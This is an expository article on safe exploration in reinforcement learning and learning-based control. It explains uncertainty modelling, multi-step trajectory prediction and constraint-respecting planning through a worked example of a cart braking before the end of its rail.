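# Safe exploration with uncertain multi-step trajectory predictions under constraints

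## The problem of learning a system without breaking its constraints

Safe exploration means collecting data about an unknown system while keeping within its constraints throughout learning. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, and in learning-based control, where engineers fit a model to a machine while it runs. Most exploration methods try actions at random or favour the ones they have tried least, and on a physical machine some of those actions do damage. The same actions are harmless in a simulator, so Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, see no need for safe exploration where a faithful simulator exists, but they add that robotics and autonomous driving seldom have one.

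A learner that must not break a constraint while learning has to predict the effects of each action before taking it. It predicts the next several steps using a model fitted to limited data, and takes the action only if the constraint still holds after allowing for the model's error.

### A cart near the end of its rail

In a simple example, a motor drives a cart along a straight rail with a hard stop at the end. The constraint is that the cart must never hit the stop. Ten times a second, a computer picks a motor command, which can speed the cart up or slow it down by at most 1.5 m/s². Friction also slows the cart. Nobody has measured it, and it may vary with speed, but the engineers are sure it contributes between 0.1 and 1.0 m/s². Full braking therefore slows the cart by between 1.6 and 2.5 m/s². The true figure in this example is 2.0 m/s², but the learner does not have this figure.

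The cart is now moving at 2 m/s and the stop is 0.9 m away. It will cover about 0.2 m in the next tenth of a second whatever the motor does, so a check that looks one step ahead passes every command, even full throttle. But braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 1 m, so a crash is already certain. A simulation of full braking would show the cart short of the stop for six steps and past it on the seventh.

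Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it, for aircraft, as a state from which every path the vehicle can fly eventually passes through a forbidden state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such states "irrecoverable" and give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer brake in time. They observe that the driver only needs to look as far ahead as the time it takes to stop. For the cart at 2 m/s, that is 1.25 seconds, or thirteen steps, with the weakest plausible friction. Their theory assumes that there is a fixed number of steps within which every irrecoverable state must lead to a violation. This excludes systems where a violation can be certain but arbitrarily far off.

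Because the friction is unknown, the stopping distance from 2 m/s could be anywhere from 0.8 m to 1.25 m. A learner that starts braking 1.25 m before the stop is safe for every friction the engineers consider possible, but it brakes a quarter of a metre earlier than the real cart needs to. To brake later and still be safe, it has to learn more about the friction without hitting the stop.

The standard terms fit the cart directly. Its *state* is its position and speed, and the *action* is the motor command. A *reward* scores each step, say for getting a load to the far end quickly, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *dynamics model* is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the *horizon* is the number of steps that a prediction or plan covers. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive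 Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, split the true dynamics into two parts:

next state = h(state, action) + g(state, action)

Here h is a prior model that the engineer writes down and g is its unknown error, so only g has to be learned from data. For the cart, h is textbook mechanics without friction and g is the effect of friction.

### What the model does not know

The prediction has two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that more data cannot remove. For example, if the rail vibrates, the same command from the same state gives a slightly different result each time. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data, as when the friction at 2 m/s has a definite value that the learner has not yet measured. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019), a dissertation at ETH Zurich, makes the same division. Exploration can shrink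 only the epistemic part, so a safety margin for vibration is permanent, while a margin for unknown friction is in principle temporary.

The classic tool for epistemic uncertainty is the *Gaussian process* (GP), a statistical model that gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ at every input. Its user first chooses a *kernel*, a function k(z, z′) that states how strongly the unknown values at two inputs z and z′ go together. In the usual choice the correlation is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. After n noisy measurements y the prediction at a new input z is

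μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

where K holds the kernel values between the measured inputs, k(z) those between them and the new input, λ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value, and the formula subtracts whatever the data explain.

Driving slowly reduces the learner's uncertainty about friction only at low speeds and slightly above them. Suppose the unknown friction term has a standard deviation of 1 before any data, in some convenient unit, the noise variance is 0.01, and the correlation fades over a length scale of 0.5 m/s. After the learner brakes once at 0.5 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.1 at that speed, 0.40 at 0.7 m/s, and 0.87 at 1.1 m/s. At 2 m/s it is practically unchanged.

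The formula for σ does not include the measured values y. With the kernel fixed, a program can therefore compute before a trial how much the trial would narrow the error band. The drawback is that even a very surprising measurement does not widen the band.

Many recent systems instead use an *ensemble* of several neural networks trained on the same data. Thomas and colleagues train each network to predict both a mean and a variance for the next state. The networks learn different functions because they start from different random weights and process the data in a different random order. Each network's variance represents the aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. If five networks predict the cart's braking as 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 m/s², the average is 2.04 m/s² and the standard deviation is 0.24 m/s². Neural networks handle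 large datasets and many dimensions better than GPs do. However, nothing in the training forces them to disagree where data are missing, and Berkenkamp notes that such models are hard to analyse in theory, so a user may have to assume that their error bounds hold.

### Calibration and the factor beta

A standard deviation is not yet a guarantee. To get an error bound, the learner multiplies σ by a *confidence multiplier* β and requires that

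|μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ β σ(z)

A *calibrated model* is one whose bounds contain the true value as often as stated. Koller and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds jointly at all the inputs they query and at every stage of learning. This is much stronger than the familiar rule that two standard deviations cover 95 per cent of cases, which concerns one input at a time. Yang and colleagues use a model without probabilities that returns a set of possible next states and is calibrated if the true next state is always in the set. Both groups then reason that if every outcome within the bounds is safe, the real outcome is safe too.

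For a GP there is a theorem that supplies β. Koller and colleagues use the form

β = B + 4λ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where γ measures how much information the data could carry about the unknown function, and B is an upper limit on how complicated that function is, as measured by the kernel. Some illustrative numbers show what drives the result. With B = 1, λ = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β comes to about 2.6. Cutting the allowed failure probability a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises it only to 2.8. Doubling B raises it to 3.6. High confidence is cheap here, and what costs is the assumption about the function, which no one can read off the data. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, a review of the field, report that bounds of this type usually depend on unknown quantities and that practitioners typically choose β by heuristics.

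### Planning with a fallback

*Model predictive control* (MPC) is the most common way to turn such predictions into actions. At each step the controller plans a sequence of actions over a finite horizon, applies the first one, and plans again from the state it actually reaches. The method suits safety work because the planning problem includes the constraints directly.

A finite plan doesn't guarantee safety after its last step. A five-step plan for the cart can satisfy the constraint on all five steps and end at full speed just short of the stop. The usual solution is to add a *safe set*, which is a region of states, and a *backup controller*, which is a known controller that keeps the constraints satisfied forever once the system is in that region. For the cart, the backup controller brakes fully and then keeps the cart still. The safe set can be every state in which the distance to the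 stop is at least v²/3.2, the stopping distance under the weakest friction. It can also be much smaller, such as only the states where the cart moves slowly in the middle of the rail. In a driving example, Koller and colleagues suggest a simple linear controller that holds the car in a small region at the centre of its lane.

The learner may leave the safe set if it can return. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) calls a state recoverable if the learner can take its own next action there, hand over to the backup controller, and re-enter the safe set within a fixed number of steps without violating a constraint. Goodall illustrates this with two trajectories of a cart balancing a pole, each drawn with its 99.99 per cent uncertainty region. Both start outside the safe set but within the constraint limits. The backup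 controller returns one to the safe set, and the other crosses the limit.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on safe learning use the word for guarantees that differ a great deal in strength. Reinforcement learning mostly works with the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), in which expected total cost must stay below a limit d:

E[cost at step 0 + cost at step 1 + …] ≤ d

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of limits on average cost to convenience. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in a weighted sum and use its existing methods. However, an average reveals little about any single run. An average limit of 1 is satisfied if every run has a cost of 1, but also if 99 runs have a cost of 0 and the hundredth has a cost of 100. Koller and colleagues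 object that violations under such a limit can be arbitrarily large and frequent, and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) raises much the same objection.

A *chance constraint* limits a probability instead. In MPC it usually applies to each step separately:

for every step t: P(violation at step t) ≤ δ

Koller and colleagues ask for more, namely that the constraint holds over the whole run with probability 1 − δ:

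P(no violation at any step) ≥ 1 − δ

These last two differ greatly, although they look alike. If each step carries an independent 1 per cent risk of violation, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation. A cart that acts ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. Over a minute, its chance of at least one violation rises to 99.8 per cent.

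Real steps are rarely independent. If the only error is a wrong value for a constant friction, the error is the same at every step, and the risk for the whole run may be hardly more than 1 per cent. The per-step guarantee does not determine whether the steps are independent. However, the risk of the run is always at most the sum of the risks of its steps, so a learner that wants 1 per cent over 100 steps can allow 0.01 per cent at each. Goodall divides the risk equally among the steps when the run has a known length, and uses shares that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum when the run has no end. Koller and colleagues apply the probability to the model instead. With probability 1 − δ, the error bounds hold everywhere and at all times, and as long as they hold, no step adds any risk.

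An expected-cost limit implies a whole-run guarantee if every step spent in violation has a cost of 1. The probability of any violation during the run is then at most the expected number of violating steps, so a limit of 0.01 caps the risk at 1 per cent. Wachi and colleagues take this inequality from earlier work in control. The limit can be much stricter than 1 per cent, however. If a cart that overruns stays past the end for fifty steps, each crash counts fifty times and the limit allows only one crash in 5,000 runs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise state that the two formulations are not equivalent, and they extend their training method to handle the whole-run probability directly over a finite horizon.

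In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with high probability over the randomness of learning and of the sampled models, the expected cost stays below its limit in every episode. Single runs may still exceed the limit, because the guarantee covers only the expected cost.

### Why the learner cannot start from nothing

A learner with no prior knowledge of the cart cannot certify any first action as safe. For every command, there is some law of motion under which it would drive the cart into the stop, and the learner has no data to rule that law out. Surviving the first action does not help much, because without further assumptions a safe result at one speed implies nothing about the next higher speed.

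Yang and colleagues prove this second point. Once the safe region is as large as the current model permits, it can grow only if the model becomes less uncertain somewhere outside the region. All the data come from inside the region, so they can reduce uncertainty outside it only if the dynamics are continuous in some sense. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz bound, which caps how fast the outcome can change as the state and action change. Suppose friction at 0.5 m/s measures 0.5 m/s² and can change by at most 1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. At 0.6 m/s it must then lie between 0.4 and 0.6 m/s², which is useful. At 2 m/s it could be as high as 2.0 m/s², which is worse than the engineers' original guess.

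The schemes with guarantees therefore rely on substantial assumptions. Koller and colleagues assume a prior model, a smooth error term, a backup controller and a safe set to start in. Goodall's method needs no prior model, but it also assumes a backup controller and its safe set, along with bounds on the disturbances. This arguably assumes away part of the problem, since somebody has to build the backup controller for a system that is not fully known. Building one is often less demanding than it sounds, because standing still or hovering is easier to certify than performing well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers; very little prior knowledge is enough to choose the book. Methods that do not assume a safe start violate constraints while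 they learn. Thomas and colleagues collect their first data with random actions, and they count the violations that occur during learning in their experiments.

### From grid maps to Gaussian processes

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that efficiency proofs for exploration at the time assumed the learner can always get from any state to any other. This would make every mistake reversible, but a helicopter cannot recover from a crash. They defined safety as the ability to return. A policy is safe at level δ if, whenever the learner is called back, a return policy takes it home with probability at least δ. (Their δ is the chance of success; in most later work it is the chance of failure.) They proved that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work in all cases. They therefore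 replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly.

Their main test was a simulated rover on real height data for a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Over 15,000 steps, the explorer without a safety constraint got stuck in a crater, and its uncertainty about the map fell by 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98 and 35,975 at 0.70. The safety constraint made the rover explore more because it kept moving. When they imposed the 0.98 constraint on the average of the possible maps, ignoring how uncertain the maps were, the rover did as badly as with no constraint.

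In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed safe exploration among its research problems. It noted that engineers often rely on hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works as long as the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but a power grid has too many ways to fail. One alternative the paper proposed was to let the learner take any action from which, according to a model, a trusted policy could still recover.

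In the same year, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) kept the grid map and the requirement to return, but the learner no longer had to be told which places were safe. It began from a few known safe points and used a Gaussian process (GP) to infer the safety of places it had not visited. The dynamics were deterministic and the map was finite. A cart has continuous position and speed, and its dynamics are unknown, so the next step was to model the dynamics with a GP. Berkenkamp's dissertation collects much of that work. Koller and colleagues combined a GP dynamics model with model predictive control (MPC), a safe set and a backup controller in SafeMPC, which plans a way back to the safe set before each action.

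## How uncertainty is carried forward over many steps

Returning to the safe set takes several steps, but a dynamics model predicts only one step ahead. To predict further, the learner has to feed the model's output back in as input. That output is a range of states, whereas the model's formulas need a single state. If the cart's speed after one step is 1.8 m/s, give or take 0.05, a Gaussian process (GP) makes one prediction for the next step starting from 1.75 m/s and another starting from 1.85 m/s.

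Wang and Zhang (2024) explain in *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* that the distribution after the second step is generally no longer Gaussian, because a nonlinear function distorts the bell shape. This distribution usually has no exact formula, so every practical method approximates it.

Errors at successive steps also tend to push in the same direction. Friction is one fixed function, so if the model underestimates it at the first step, it will probably underestimate it at the second, when the cart's speed is almost the same. A list of separate one-step standard deviations does not capture this correlation.

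The crudest approach is to ignore the uncertainty and follow the mean prediction at each step. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used this as a baseline in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They note that small biases can compound quickly and that a single predicted path gives no indication of the prediction's quality.

### Keeping a mean and a covariance

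Most GP controllers approximate the state at every step by a Gaussian. Each step takes a mean m, a covariance matrix S and an action u, and returns a new mean and covariance. S describes the spread of the state's components and how they vary together.

Wang and Zhang derive the update from two standard rules of probability. The new mean is the average of the model's predictions over all the states the system might be in. The new covariance has two parts: the average variance the model would give if the current state were exact, and the spread of the mean predictions as the current state varies. Neither part has a simple formula for a curved function, so the method replaces the prior model h and the GP mean μ with their tangents at m. This gives

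m′ = h(m, u) + μ(m, u)

S′ = A S Aᵀ + Σ(m, u) + Q

A contains the slopes of h + μ with respect to the state, Σ contains the GP's variances at the mean m, and Q is the covariance of the system's own randomness. The first term of S′ stretches or shrinks the old uncertainty, and the other two add new uncertainty. The tangent ignores the curvature of h + μ, and the method evaluates the GP's variance only at m, although the edge of the predicted range may lie further from the data. Both approximations are good while the range is small and get worse as it grows.

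*Mean-equivalent* propagation takes less computation because it leaves the slope of μ out of A. Suppose the state has a variance of 0.04, the prior model has a slope of 1 and the GP adds a variance of 0.01. If the learned correction has a slope of 0.3, the full update gives 1.3² × 0.04 + 0.01, or about 0.078, while mean-equivalent propagation gives 0.05. With a slope of −0.3, the full update gives about 0.030, so 0.05 is too high. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses an even simpler version, in which each new covariance is the GP's variance at the current mean, so uncertainty doesn't accumulate over the steps. This was acceptable because the method used these predictions only to plan for performance, and a separate plan with stricter predictions kept the system safe.

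*Moment matching* averages the GP's prediction over the whole Gaussian input instead of drawing a tangent. *The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) credits Agathe Girard and co-workers with showing in 2003 that this average has an exact formula for the squared exponential kernel, the most common smooth kernel. The method then fits a new Gaussian with the computed mean and variance and uses it as the input to the next step. PILCO, a policy-search method that Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011, predicts its trajectories this way.

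The formula is exact for one step from a Gaussian input, but refitting a Gaussian loses the shape of the resulting distribution. For example, a pole balanced upright may fall to the left or to the right. If it ends up at −1 or +1 with equal chance, the matching Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it wrongly makes staying upright the most likely outcome. Wang and Zhang report that in typical control loops the formula's gain over the tangent method can be small, since the state distribution is refitted as a Gaussian after each step.

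*Safe Model Based Policy Search* (Polymenakos, 2020) gives an example in which moment matching misses trajectories that matter for safety. Only trajectories that start within a distance of 1 from zero settle at zero. As the initial spread widens, more trajectories start outside this range, but the two-standard-deviation band from moment matching does not widen to cover them. Polymenakos derives a wider band that contains at least a chosen share of the trajectories but requires more computation. This guarantee assumes that the variance of the Gaussian process (GP) is right, and it does not bound the error between the GP and the real system.

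### The same error at every step

Suppose the real system moves further at each step than the model predicts, always by the same unknown amount, and the learner's uncertainty about this amount has a standard deviation of s. After 25 steps the total error is 25 times that amount, so its standard deviation is 25s. A learner that treats the 25 errors as independent adds their variances instead. It gets a total variance of 25s² and a standard deviation of 5s, so its error band is five times too narrow.

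The update for S′ above makes this mistake. With A = 1 and a GP variance of s², it adds s² at every step. It omits the covariance between the current state and the model's error, even though the same error helped produce that state. Adding the variances is correct for aleatoric uncertainty, because the vibration in the rail is different each time. Two sources of uncertainty that are the same size at one step can therefore differ fivefold in standard deviation after 25 steps, and a method that merges them into one variance cannot get both right.

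Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, built pairs of systems with identical one-step predictions to show the effect. One pair follows the rule

x′ = 0.95x + θ + noise

In one system the offset θ is an unknown constant, and in the other it takes a new random value at every step. Over 20,000 simulated trajectories of each system, the constant offset produced a much wider spread. A constant offset eventually shifts the state by θ/(1 − 0.95) = 20θ. Offsets that change at every step partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their combined effect settles at only about 3.2 times that of a single offset.

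Real problems fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on how far the state moves per step relative to the kernel's length scale. When the cart brakes from 2 m/s at 2 m/s², its speed changes by 0.2 m/s per step. With a length scale of 0.5 m/s, the friction errors at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.92 before any data are observed, so the error behaves much more like a constant than like independent noise.

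Ridderbusch and colleagues worked out a case with an exact solution. A quantity x changes at the rate −ax + B, where B is an unknown constant with variance β. The true variance of x settles at β/a². The step-by-step update, with time steps of length h, settles at

(β/a²) × ah/(2 − ah)

With a = 1 and h = 0.1, this is about 5 per cent of the true variance. With h = 0.01 it is 0.5 per cent. Shortening the time step, which normally makes a simulation more accurate, makes the variance worse here because B is in effect redrawn at every step. Solving each step exactly still gives about 5 per cent for h = 0.1. Adding the covariance between x and B to the update removes the error. They trace the independence assumption to the 2003 work by Girard's group and conclude that later moment-matching predictions have probably understated the uncertainty, although they say the extent needs further study.

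Assuming that errors are independent across steps can also make the band too wide. In x′ = −0.9x + θ, deviations change sign at every step, so a constant error mostly cancels itself and the deviation settles at about 0.53θ. Independent errors of the same size give a standard deviation about 2.3 times that of a single error. For slow, smooth systems such as a braking cart, however, the assumption makes the band too narrow, which is dangerous.

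Hewing and colleagues describe several ways to keep the correlation. In the most exact one, a program draws a first state from the GP's prediction and adds it to the GP's data as if it were a measurement before drawing the second state. Each sampled trajectory is then consistent with a single friction function. Another approach approximates the GP as a weighted sum of fixed curves and draws the weights once, which gives a complete function that a program can use to simulate any number of steps. A separate family of safe methods checks plans against a set of such functions.

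The third approach keeps the tangent approximation but calculates the covariances between all pairs of steps along the mean path. It matched the exact simulation almost perfectly for the constant offset. It made large errors when the unknown was a gain, as in x′ = (0.95 + θ)x, because it evaluates uncertainty only along the mean path, where the effect of θ vanishes as the path approaches zero.

### Ellipsoids that contain every plausible state

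Koller and colleagues do not estimate a distribution over trajectories. They compute an outer bound on the *reachable set*, which contains all states the system could be in after a given number of steps, given what is uncertain. The bound is an ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q, made up of all points x with

(x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1

One step takes an ellipsoid and an action and produces a new ellipsoid, as follows.

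1. Replace the prior model h with its tangent at the centre, and the unknown error g with the GP's mean there. A tangent turns one ellipsoid into another, here with centre h + μ and shape A Q Aᵀ, where A contains the slopes of h alone.

2. Bound the error of this approximation in each coordinate by

 d = β σ + L_g l + ½ L_∇h l²

 where σ is the GP's standard deviation at the centre and l is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the GP's error at the centre. The second covers changes in g away from the centre, with L_g as the limit on how fast g can change. The third covers the curvature of h.

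3. The bounds ±d form a box. Enclose it in a second ellipsoid.

4. Add the two ellipsoids, meaning every point of one plus every point of the other. The sum is generally not an ellipsoid, so enclose it in one with shape (1 + 1/c)Q₁ + (1 + c)Q₂. The choice c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂) gives the smallest sum of squared axes.

The resulting ellipsoid becomes the input to the next step. Every approximation contains the set it replaces, so if the GP's error bounds hold, the true state lies inside the ellipsoid at every step. Koller and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain the true state with probability at least 1 − δ, jointly for all steps and all the plans the learner makes. The planner can then require each ellipsoid to lie within the constraints.

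This bound avoids the independence error because it does not treat errors as random draws that might cancel. For the constant error in the earlier example, the widths add up to 25βs. However, the bound is too conservative because it allows the error to take its worst value at every step, even in combinations that no single friction function could produce, such as much more friction than expected at 1.8 m/s and much less at 1.79 m/s.

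Enclosing a box in an ellipsoid adds further slack. In two dimensions, the smallest ellipse around a box has 57 per cent more area than the box. In four dimensions, the number needed to describe the state of a cart with a pole, the smallest ellipsoid has almost five times the volume of the box. The method repeats this enclosure at every step, starting each time from the enlarged set.

Koller and colleagues offer an alternative that also takes the tangent of the GP's mean. The error bound then becomes

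d = β (σ + L_σ l) + ½ (L_∇h + L_∇μ) l²

The constant L_g, which nobody could calculate from data because it described the unknown function, no longer appears. The new constants describe h, μ and σ, which the learner already has, so a program can find these constants by numerical search. The resulting sets may also be smaller, because the tangent follows the learned trend in g instead of treating g as flat.

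The proof applies to deterministic systems with noisy measurements. A cart on a vibrating rail would need an extra allowance at each step, which would require a hard limit on the vibration. The 2018 experiments also used β = 2 because the theoretical value can be conservative, so the reliability of the sets in those experiments depended on this choice.

### How feedback slows the growth

In one dimension an ellipsoid is an interval, and the enclosure in step 4 is exact, so radii simply add. If h is straight and βσ stays at 0.1, the radius follows

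r′ = L r + 0.1

where L combines the slope of h with the limit L_g. The table starts from an exactly measured state, with r = 0.

| Steps | L = 1.2 | L = 1.0 | L = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 18.67 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

Each step adds the same new error in all three columns. When L is above 1, the system amplifies old errors and the radius grows exponentially. When L is 1, the radius grows in proportion to the number of steps. When L is below 1, it approaches a limit of 0.1/(1 − L), which is 0.25 for L = 0.6.

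A planner can lower L without any new data. The large sets come from assuming that the learner will carry out a fixed list of actions whatever happens. In reality it will measure the state at each step and can correct for deviations. Koller and colleagues therefore plan with a rule

action = k + K (x − p)

where k is the planned action, x − p is the measured deviation from the centre of the ellipsoid, and K is a matrix of correction strengths. The slope matrix A becomes A + BK, where B describes how strongly the action affects the next state. They fix K in advance and let the planner choose only k. Engineers have long used the same idea in *tube-based* MPC, which keeps a system inside a narrow tube around a planned path.

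In the example, suppose the action enters with B = 1. Lowering the slope by 0.6 then requires K = −0.6, and the radius after ten steps is about 0.25 instead of 2.6. At the edge of an interval with radius 0.25, the correction is 0.15, so the planned action must stay at least 0.15 from the motor's limits. The correction also makes the action depend on the uncertain state, so the error terms have to cover the variation in the action too. Koller and colleagues include this variation by measuring l over states and actions together.

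For the cart, this means that feedback helps least in an emergency. If the plan already uses full braking power, the cart cannot brake harder to correct an overshoot. To benefit from feedback, the plan has to use gentler braking and keep the rest in reserve, so the cart must start braking earlier.

### Sampled rollouts through an ensemble

Neural networks have no equivalent of the moment-matching formulas, and they often model contacts and impacts for which a Gaussian is a poor fit. PETS, a method by Chua and colleagues, instead simulates many individual trajectories, or *rollouts*. It trains five networks, each on a different random resample of the data. For each candidate sequence of actions, it makes 20 copies of the current state. At each step, it passes each copy through one of the networks, which outputs a Gaussian, and samples the next state from that Gaussian. The 20 resulting trajectories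 can split into separate groups, as with the falling pole.

The program must also assign a network to each copy. In one variant, which Chua and colleagues call TS∞, a copy keeps the same network for the whole rollout. In the other, TS1, it switches to a random network at every step, which brings back the independence error.

The five networks from the earlier example predict that full braking slows the cart by 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 m/s². If each rollout uses one network throughout, the predicted stopping distances from 2 m/s range from 0.83 m to 1.18 m, with a standard deviation of about 12 cm. If the rollouts switch networks at every step, high and low predictions cancel within each rollout, so nearly all of them stop close to 0.98 m, with a standard deviation of about 4 cm. The rail ends 1.1 m away, so one network in five predicts a crash, but well under 1 per cent of the rollouts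 that switch networks end in one.

Keeping one network also makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Copies that share a network differ only through the random draws, so the average variance within each group estimates the aleatoric part. The variance between the group averages estimates the epistemic part, which is the one an exploring learner needs.

On four simulated control tasks, Chua and colleagues found that the type of model mattered more than the propagation method. Ensembles of networks that output a variance generally did best, and single networks that output only a point prediction did worst. More advanced propagation methods brought only minor improvements. Moment matching was competitive on low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner.

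These experiments measured reward, which depends on average behaviour, whereas a constraint depends on the worst plausible trajectories. Switching removes those trajectories, so the results are weak evidence about which method is safe. Twenty rollouts are also few for judging safety. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of a violation, 20 independent rollouts contain no violation 82 per cent of the time. More rollouts would reduce this sampling error but would still cover only the five functions in the ensemble.

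### Separating the two uncertainties within a rollout

Many reinforcement learning methods use rollouts as artificial training data for a policy. The spread between networks harms this data by making the imagined system look more random than the real one. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary sampled rollouts drift away from the real distribution within a few steps, even in a toy problem. The paper's alternative, Infoprop, removes the epistemic part of the uncertainty at every step and records how much there was.

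Infoprop treats a sampled prediction as a noisy observation of the real next state. It averages the networks' predictions to estimate that state's mean and aleatoric variance, and gets the variance of the noise from the disagreement between the networks' means. It then infers what the real state probably was, given the sampled prediction.

Suppose the aleatoric variance is 0.04 and the epistemic variance is 0.01. An ordinary rollout samples the next state with the total variance, 0.05. For Gaussian noise, the best estimate of the real state lies 0.04/0.05, or 80 per cent, of the way from the mean to the sampled value, with a remaining variance of 0.008. Infoprop draws the next state from this narrower distribution. Over many draws, the variance of Infoprop's next states is 0.8² × 0.05 + 0.008 = 0.04, which is the aleatoric variance alone.

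The remaining variance measures how much uncertainty the model's limited knowledge adds to the step. Infoprop converts this variance to entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and stops a rollout if a single step's entropy is higher than that of 99 per cent of predictions on real data, or if the total over the rollout reaches a set limit. The limit is 100 times the entropy of a very precise prediction, defined as the first percentile on real data.

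On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution. Two earlier methods stopped at 10 or 11 steps, and their data still contained severe outliers. Longer rollouts did not help on the more complex simulated humanoid, where learning became unstable. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the policy learner reacts to the new data. Infoprop also assumes that the average of the networks has no bias and that the networks do not underestimate the system's randomness in the region where it uses them.

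Infoprop removes epistemic uncertainty from its predictions to estimate how the real system most probably behaves. A learner that checks a constraint must keep that uncertainty, because the check has to cover all the ways the system might behave. If the five networks disagree about how well a cart's brakes work, removing their disagreement produces predictions that assume average brakes. Infoprop's stopping rule is more useful for safety because it identifies when a prediction becomes too uncertain to use for planning.

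### Predicting a later state directly

All these methods repeat a one-step model, and each repetition adds error. Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues avoid this in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* with a network that takes the current state, a number of steps h and a controller's settings, and outputs the state h steps later. A network that took the full list of actions would need more inputs for every extra step. A few controller settings can replace that list as long as the same controller runs the whole time.

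Any two points on a recorded trajectory form a training example for the network, so a trajectory of 200 steps yields almost 20,000 examples instead of about 200. The predicted uncertainty can also shrink later in the trajectory, whereas it usually grows with every step when a one-step model is applied repeatedly. For example, if every controller in the data eventually brings a robot arm to rest at its target, the predicted uncertainty can be high during the movement and low at the end.

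Lambert and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated cart with a pole, a simulated robot arm, and a small quadrotor in simulation and in real flight. Their models were less accurate than the one-step models for predictions shorter than 25 steps, but clearly better after about 50 steps, with up to ten times lower mean squared error. The one-step models had one advantage in the comparison, because they received the true sequence of actions. The real-flight result is weaker evidence than the others because it rests on 16 trajectories with the same controller settings, and the group tested the models on their training trajectories.

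The direct-prediction models were harder to use for control. On the cart-pole task, they gave better results than a one-step model when the planner made a single plan at the start, but a one-step model with replanning at every step did better than both. Direct prediction is poorly suited to replanning because its training data must come from periods when the controller settings did not change. Lambert and colleagues expect these models to generalise across similar trajectories of one task, but less well to the rest of the state space.

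Frauenknecht and colleagues observe that trajectory models and similar designs take considerable extra effort to train, and that simpler one-step models often give the best results. In their 2018 work on safe exploration, Koller and colleagues tested return plans of one to five steps, well inside the range where Lambert's one-step models were more accurate. A return plan must also satisfy the constraint at every step. A direct model predicts each step separately, and its design doesn't ensure that the predictions form a path the system could follow.

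## Planning only actions that leave a safe way back

A planner compares many candidate action sequences at every step, so it needs a quick way to test whether a predicted range of states respects the constraints. The test is simplest for limits of the form

hᵀx ≤ b

where x is the state, h is a list of weights and b is the limit. If the cart's state is its position and speed, then h = (1, 0) picks out the position, and b is the location of the stop. Several limits of this kind together enclose a region with flat sides.

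### From a predicted range to a stricter limit

An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q respects the limit if its farthest point in the direction of h does. Every point of the ellipsoid has the form p + Q^½ s, where Q^½ is the matrix square root of Q and s is a vector of length at most 1. At such a point,

hᵀx = hᵀp + (Q^½ h)ᵀ s

The last term is largest when s has length 1 and points the same way as Q^½ h. It then equals the length of Q^½ h, which is √(hᵀQh). The whole ellipsoid therefore respects the limit exactly when

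hᵀp + √(hᵀQh) ≤ b

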